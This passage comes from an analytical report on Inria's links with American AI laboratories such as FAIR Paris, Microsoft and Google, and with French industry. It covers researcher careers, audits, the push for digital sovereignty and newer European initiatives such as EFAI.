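Asterès classified the destinations of 32 people who had left. Nine were at Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, six at Google DeepMind in Paris and three at Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris. Only three had gone into French public research. Most of the others were at start-ups or at large companies such as Apple and Microsoft. Excluding those still working on their theses, 93 per cent of the people in the study worked in France.

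Former FAIR Paris staff also founded companies. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked there, as had three of Kyutai's six and a co-founder of Nabla, which makes software to reduce doctors' paperwork. Asterès acknowledges that it cannot show that working at FAIR caused these successes. It also does not separate people who trained at Inria from those who trained elsewhere, so its findings do not show what became of Inria's students specifically.

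The theses shared by FAIR and Inria supplied people to French start-ups, but Mistral's founders were not among them. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from FAIR but did not write their theses at Inria. The third founder, Arthur Mensch, did train at Inria, whose *Activity Report 2018* (2018) lists him in its Parietal team, as a co-author of Mairal's, but he came to Mistral from Google DeepMind, not FAIR. Sablayrolles, who did a shared thesis, joined Mistral as an employee. Alexandre Défossez, a co-founder of Kyutai, had divided his doctorate between FAIR and Inria's SIERRA team.

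### FAIR Paris since 2025

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR. The following month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company. It is unclear how many of the lost jobs were in Paris. Asterès had counted 22 doctoral students still working on their theses there in April 2025, and some of those theses would normally run into 2027 or 2028.

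It is also unclear whether Meta still recruits students with Inria. Its notice for doctoral students at FAIR Paris offers three-year contracts and lists Inria among the institutions where they can enrol, along with the CNRS, PSL and Sorbonne University. The notice must date from after October 2021, when Facebook took the name Meta, so the arrangement outlasted the original programme's first years. But the notice is undated and may have stayed online long after hiring stopped.

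## Agreements with other companies and the dispute over who gains

Microsoft and Facebook dealt with Inria mostly one to one. Inria has also worked with American companies alongside French ones, and it shares a senior researcher with Google. Most of these arrangements began in or soon after 2018, the year Inria decided to put French industry first.

### PRAIRIE, scikit-learn and a post shared with Google

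PRAIRIE was selected in a competition for interdisciplinary AI institutes that President Macron announced in March 2018. Inria proposed it with the CNRS, the Institut Pasteur, the Université de Paris and PSL University. The Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)* lists sixteen industrial partners. Seven were French: Engie, Faurecia, Idemia, PSA, Sanofi, Suez and Valeo. Six were American: Amazon, Facebook, GE Healthcare, Google, Microsoft and Pfizer. DeepMind, in London, belonged to Google's parent company. Nokia Bell Labs had a Finnish owner, and Naver Labs a South Korean one.

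French firms could join on the same terms as American ones, but they probably did not benefit equally. Google and Facebook had AI laboratories in Paris that could hire students and build on results immediately, whereas a water company such as Suez would have had fewer researchers able to do so. It is unclear which of the sixteen companies still take part, but the list must have changed somewhat because PSA merged into Stellantis in 2021.

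Scikit-learn is a free library of standard machine-learning methods, used, for example, to predict demand or sort customers into groups. Inria led its development, and from 2018 companies helped pay for its upkeep through a consortium at Inria's foundation. Early members included Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, as well as the French groups AXA and BNP Paribas Cardif. It is unclear how much each paid. In 2023 Inria helped set up a company, Probabl, which now employs many of the library's main developers.

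Bruno Sportisse, Inria's head since 2018, told a parliamentary hearing on digital sovereignty that developers, training courses and companies gather around an AI toolkit, and that whoever controls the toolkit can steer them and recruit from them, even when the code is open (Assemblée nationale, *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse*, 2021). He said that Facebook had a key role in PyTorch and Google in TensorFlow, while France was lucky to have scikit-learn. On this view, the consortium suited Inria well because American companies were helping pay for a French toolkit, as long as they did not come to direct it.

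Google's link with Inria was through one person. *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024), by Hcéres, the public body that evaluates French research institutes, mentions a research director who divided her work between Inria and Google and had recently won the Körber prize for European science. The 2023 winner was Cordelia Schmid, who had supervised Alexandre Sablayrolles's joint thesis with Facebook. Inria had issued a note in April 2016 on the legal and practical conditions for researchers who work part-time in a company, but it is unclear how Schmid split her hours or how Inria and Google divided her results.

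Hcéres cited the prize as evidence that working with large US technology companies did not harm the scientific impact of a researcher or of Inria. One career is weak evidence, especially as Schmid was already a leading figure in computer vision.

### Counting the agreements

AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, compiled a list of links between companies and French AI laboratories from 2015 to 2019. In AFIA's *Relations Industriels* (2019), 21 entries name Inria:

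| Type of link | With French partners | With American companies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFRE theses | 2 | 0 |
| Industrial contracts | 5 | 0 |
| Subsidised joint projects | 13 | 1 (Xerox) |

The list does not give nationalities. The table counts Alcatel-Lucent and INA as French. INA is a public broadcasting archive, not a company.

The zeros are misleading. The Thoth team alone had three CIFRE students with Facebook, more than AFIA's list shows for Inria with all companies combined. AFIA invited readers to send in additions, but evidently nobody sent these. The list has no entries for Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Amazon, though it does include eight CIFRE theses with another American company, IBM, at other French laboratories. It also lists some Inria teams under their own names, such as LEAR, Thoth's predecessor.

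Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues (2018), five inspectors who audited Inria for the research and economy ministers, had better data, covering all its fields. They found in *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique* that 230 companies had signed research contracts with Inria between 2012 and 2016. Only 18 had signed three or more, and nearly a third of those were foreign. In May 2017 Inria gave the inspectors a list of twelve companies with which it had longer relationships. Microsoft and Facebook were the only American companies on the list, and three were Asian (Fujitsu, Huawei and Samsung). Microsoft was one of only two with a joint laboratory.

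American companies were therefore a small minority of Inria's partners, though Microsoft was among the closest. I would not draw finer conclusions from the data, because income from contracts with companies grew by between 11 and 44 per cent over the period, depending on which of Inria's figures the inspectors used.

According to the audit, companies that paid Inria to supervise a CIFRE thesis were charged between €3,750 and €20,000 a year, with an average of €8,711. Over three years, the average fee comes to about €26,000, which would raise the company's net cost in the earlier example from about €41,700 to about €68,000, before any tax credit on the fee.

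### The priority for French industry

The inspectors thought that Inria worked too little with companies of any nationality. Inria earned €5.7 million from contract research in 2016, or 2.47 per cent of its budget, and had the lowest contract income of the eight research institutes they compared. The inspectors suggested that a comfortable budget let Inria's teams choose their partners and gave them little reason to look for more. Many researchers also saw work for companies as a service outside their job.

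Inria's reputation attracted large digital groups with their own research departments, but it meant much less to small firms or to large firms in other industries. French companies could not always use research as advanced as Inria's. Lartail and colleagues feared that Inria would respond by turning too far towards the large American digital companies, which had big budgets for patronage.

Inria changed course that same year. Its new performance contract covered 2019 to 2023, though the ministers did not sign it until 18 February 2020. The preamble, which Sportisse read out to the deputies, describes Inria as a tool of the nation's digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy. One of the contract's four main aims was to give French industry priority when transferring research to companies. Inria was to do this through partnerships with individual companies, project-teams shared with them, training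 for their staff and support for start-ups.

According to Hcéres's evaluation, published in March 2024, Inria had signed 16 strategic agreements with French companies since 2019 and set up six project-teams with them, mostly with large groups. It had also started joint research programmes with companies such as the cloud provider OVH and the post office. Interviewees told the evaluators that simple, practical contract terms on intellectual property had made partnerships much easier. In 2016, Inria's managers had blamed a fall in collaborative projects partly on difficult negotiations over intellectual property.

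The evaluators concluded that the priority given to French industry had been well received and already seemed fruitful. Results were less impressive for smaller firms, which still played little part in the joint teams, and for start-ups. Inria aimed to support 100 start-up projects a year from 2023, but its Startup Studio had supported 103 between September 2019 and December 2022, or about 31 a year, and had failed to raise enough money to expand. Research contracts brought in €11 million in 2024, nearly twice the 2016 figure, but the 2024 figure includes public clients, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from companies.

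The new policy did not end the work with American companies. Inria still let individual researchers cooperate with them, and the Joint Centre with Microsoft launched two projects in 2021. Hcéres advised Inria to keep its emphasis on sovereignty but to work out a strategy for how the institute and its teams should deal with the big international digital companies, because these companies could steer research and attract talented people.

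The evaluators also wanted the next contract to continue the 2019–2023 strategy. It is unclear whether the current contract, which runs to 2028, keeps the priority for French industry in the same terms or follows their advice on American companies.

### The case on each side

The first argument against the partnerships is that the state pays for training that benefits American companies. It funds most of a researcher's education and, on the figures given earlier, up to two-thirds of the cost of employing a CIFRE student. If the researcher then joins an American company, the company gains the skills and can put its name on the papers. Inria shares the credit for work such as the DINO models, but the company can use that work to recruit the next group of students.

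Defenders reply that the results are open to everybody, and Inria's software record supports them. Of the 537 programs that it released under a licence in 2022, 462 had a free licence. But a company with its own data and tens of thousands of processors can do more with a new training method than a French start-up can, even if both are free to use it. Sportisse's point about toolkits also applies, because Facebook could give PyTorch away and still gain influence over the people who used it.

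Critics also argue that American companies can influence researchers who stay in public research. Hcéres observed that because large models require enormous investment, the American giants can use their wealth to promote among academics the lines of research most likely to strengthen their own economic power. An Inria researcher may choose a subject because only Meta or Google has the computers for it. The union's worry in 2006 about who would control long-term research was a narrower form of this concern.

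It also weakens one of the best arguments for the partnerships, that they give public researchers access to computing power. Both claims can be true, because access to Facebook's machines also made it more attractive to study problems that needed them. Researchers similarly told Lartail and colleagues that they needed companies' data to test their algorithms, and that companies raised basic questions they would not have come across in academic work.

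The remaining arguments in favour concern jobs and new companies. American laboratories in Paris employ people who might otherwise have gone to California, and some of their former staff, including people who left FAIR Paris, have founded French companies. Very few of those who left FAIR Paris went into French public research, however, so the benefit to France is clearer than the benefit to Inria.

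Who gains can also be disputed when the partner is French. The national research funding agency, the ANR, stopped supporting LearnClues, a joint laboratory between Inria and the French company Tinyclues. Inria was to receive no financial return, which the agency considered a public subsidy to the company.

### Sportisse's position and the evidence on careers

Both sides can cite Sportisse's testimony of 18 March 2021. He told the deputies that France needed to train more people in digital subjects and use their skills, while preventing the large American and Chinese platforms from capturing them. "Without fighters", he said, France could not wage the battle for digital sovereignty. He warned that public research could not compete if the big international companies hired every researcher.

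Later in the same hearing he said that he was not particularly worried about a brain drain from public research, and acknowledged that not everyone agreed. He thought the important thing was to keep people coming in, and that it was normal for others to leave. He hoped that those who left would go first to French companies and then to European ones. He did not want to build walls between companies and public research.

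The two statements are compatible because the first was a warning about losing everyone, while the second was about ordinary departures. But his reassurance depends on new researchers continuing to arrive, which can be checked.

The supply of researchers held up in the years around his testimony. According to Hcéres, Inria recruited 182 researchers to permanent or open-ended posts between 2018 and 2022, compared with 99 in the previous five years. About one applicant in eight succeeded. Of the researchers hired on a new type of open-ended contract, 45 per cent were foreign. But applications fell in 2022 from their level in the previous two years, and the government's plan to cut 107 posts in 2026 suggests that recruitment may since have become harder.

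The number of people who leave for any one American laboratory also looks small beside Inria's normal turnover. Nearly 1,000 young scientists join and leave Inria each year, and its teams had 1,559 doctoral students at the end of 2022. FAIR Paris had 64 doctoral students from all its academic partners over about ten years.

These totals show little about particular fields. Inria's computer-vision researchers in Grenoble lost Matthijs Douze and Jakob Verbeek to Facebook, and Schmid began dividing her time between Inria and Google. Hiring three junior researchers in other subjects would balance the numbers but would not replace the people who could supervise the next computer-vision theses. The critics therefore have a better case about a few strong teams than about Inria as a whole.

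Inria knew little about where its staff went after they left. It surveyed scientific staff whose temporary contracts ended between June 2015 and May 2016, and found that eleven months later all the postdocs and 78 per cent of the engineers had new jobs. Lartail and colleagues recommended a broader study of careers. A survey that recorded each person's employer and country, and did so again five years later, would do more to settle the dispute than any of the figures above.

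There is even less evidence on pay. The ANRT's average salary for CIFRE students covers companies of every nationality, and it is unclear how much more American laboratories in Paris pay experienced researchers than Inria does. If the gap is large, as seems likely, giving French industry priority will not close it, because French companies also compete for these researchers.

### European alternatives in 2026

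Inria has increasingly sought partners in Germany. Sportisse told the deputies in 2021 that Inria had chosen a strategic partnership with DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence. The two have since founded a French-German AI centre, which DFKI presents as a contribution to Europe's digital sovereignty. Inria also helped lead a dialogue between French and German companies that began in Berlin in January 2025. Institut Mines-Télécom, which also helped lead the dialogue, says the resulting report proposes ways to build a sovereign European AI industry.

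A much larger project followed on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory. The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

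That is about €160 million a year, or half of Inria's income in 2024. Facebook's 2018 investment in French AI was €10 million, also over five years. If the money arrives, EFAI could offer researchers in Europe the computing power that made laboratories such as FAIR attractive, without requiring them to work for an American company.

It is not yet clear whether Inria will take part. If it does not, EFAI could become another well-funded employer competing for Inria's researchers, though those who joined it would stay in Europe, as Sportisse hopes.
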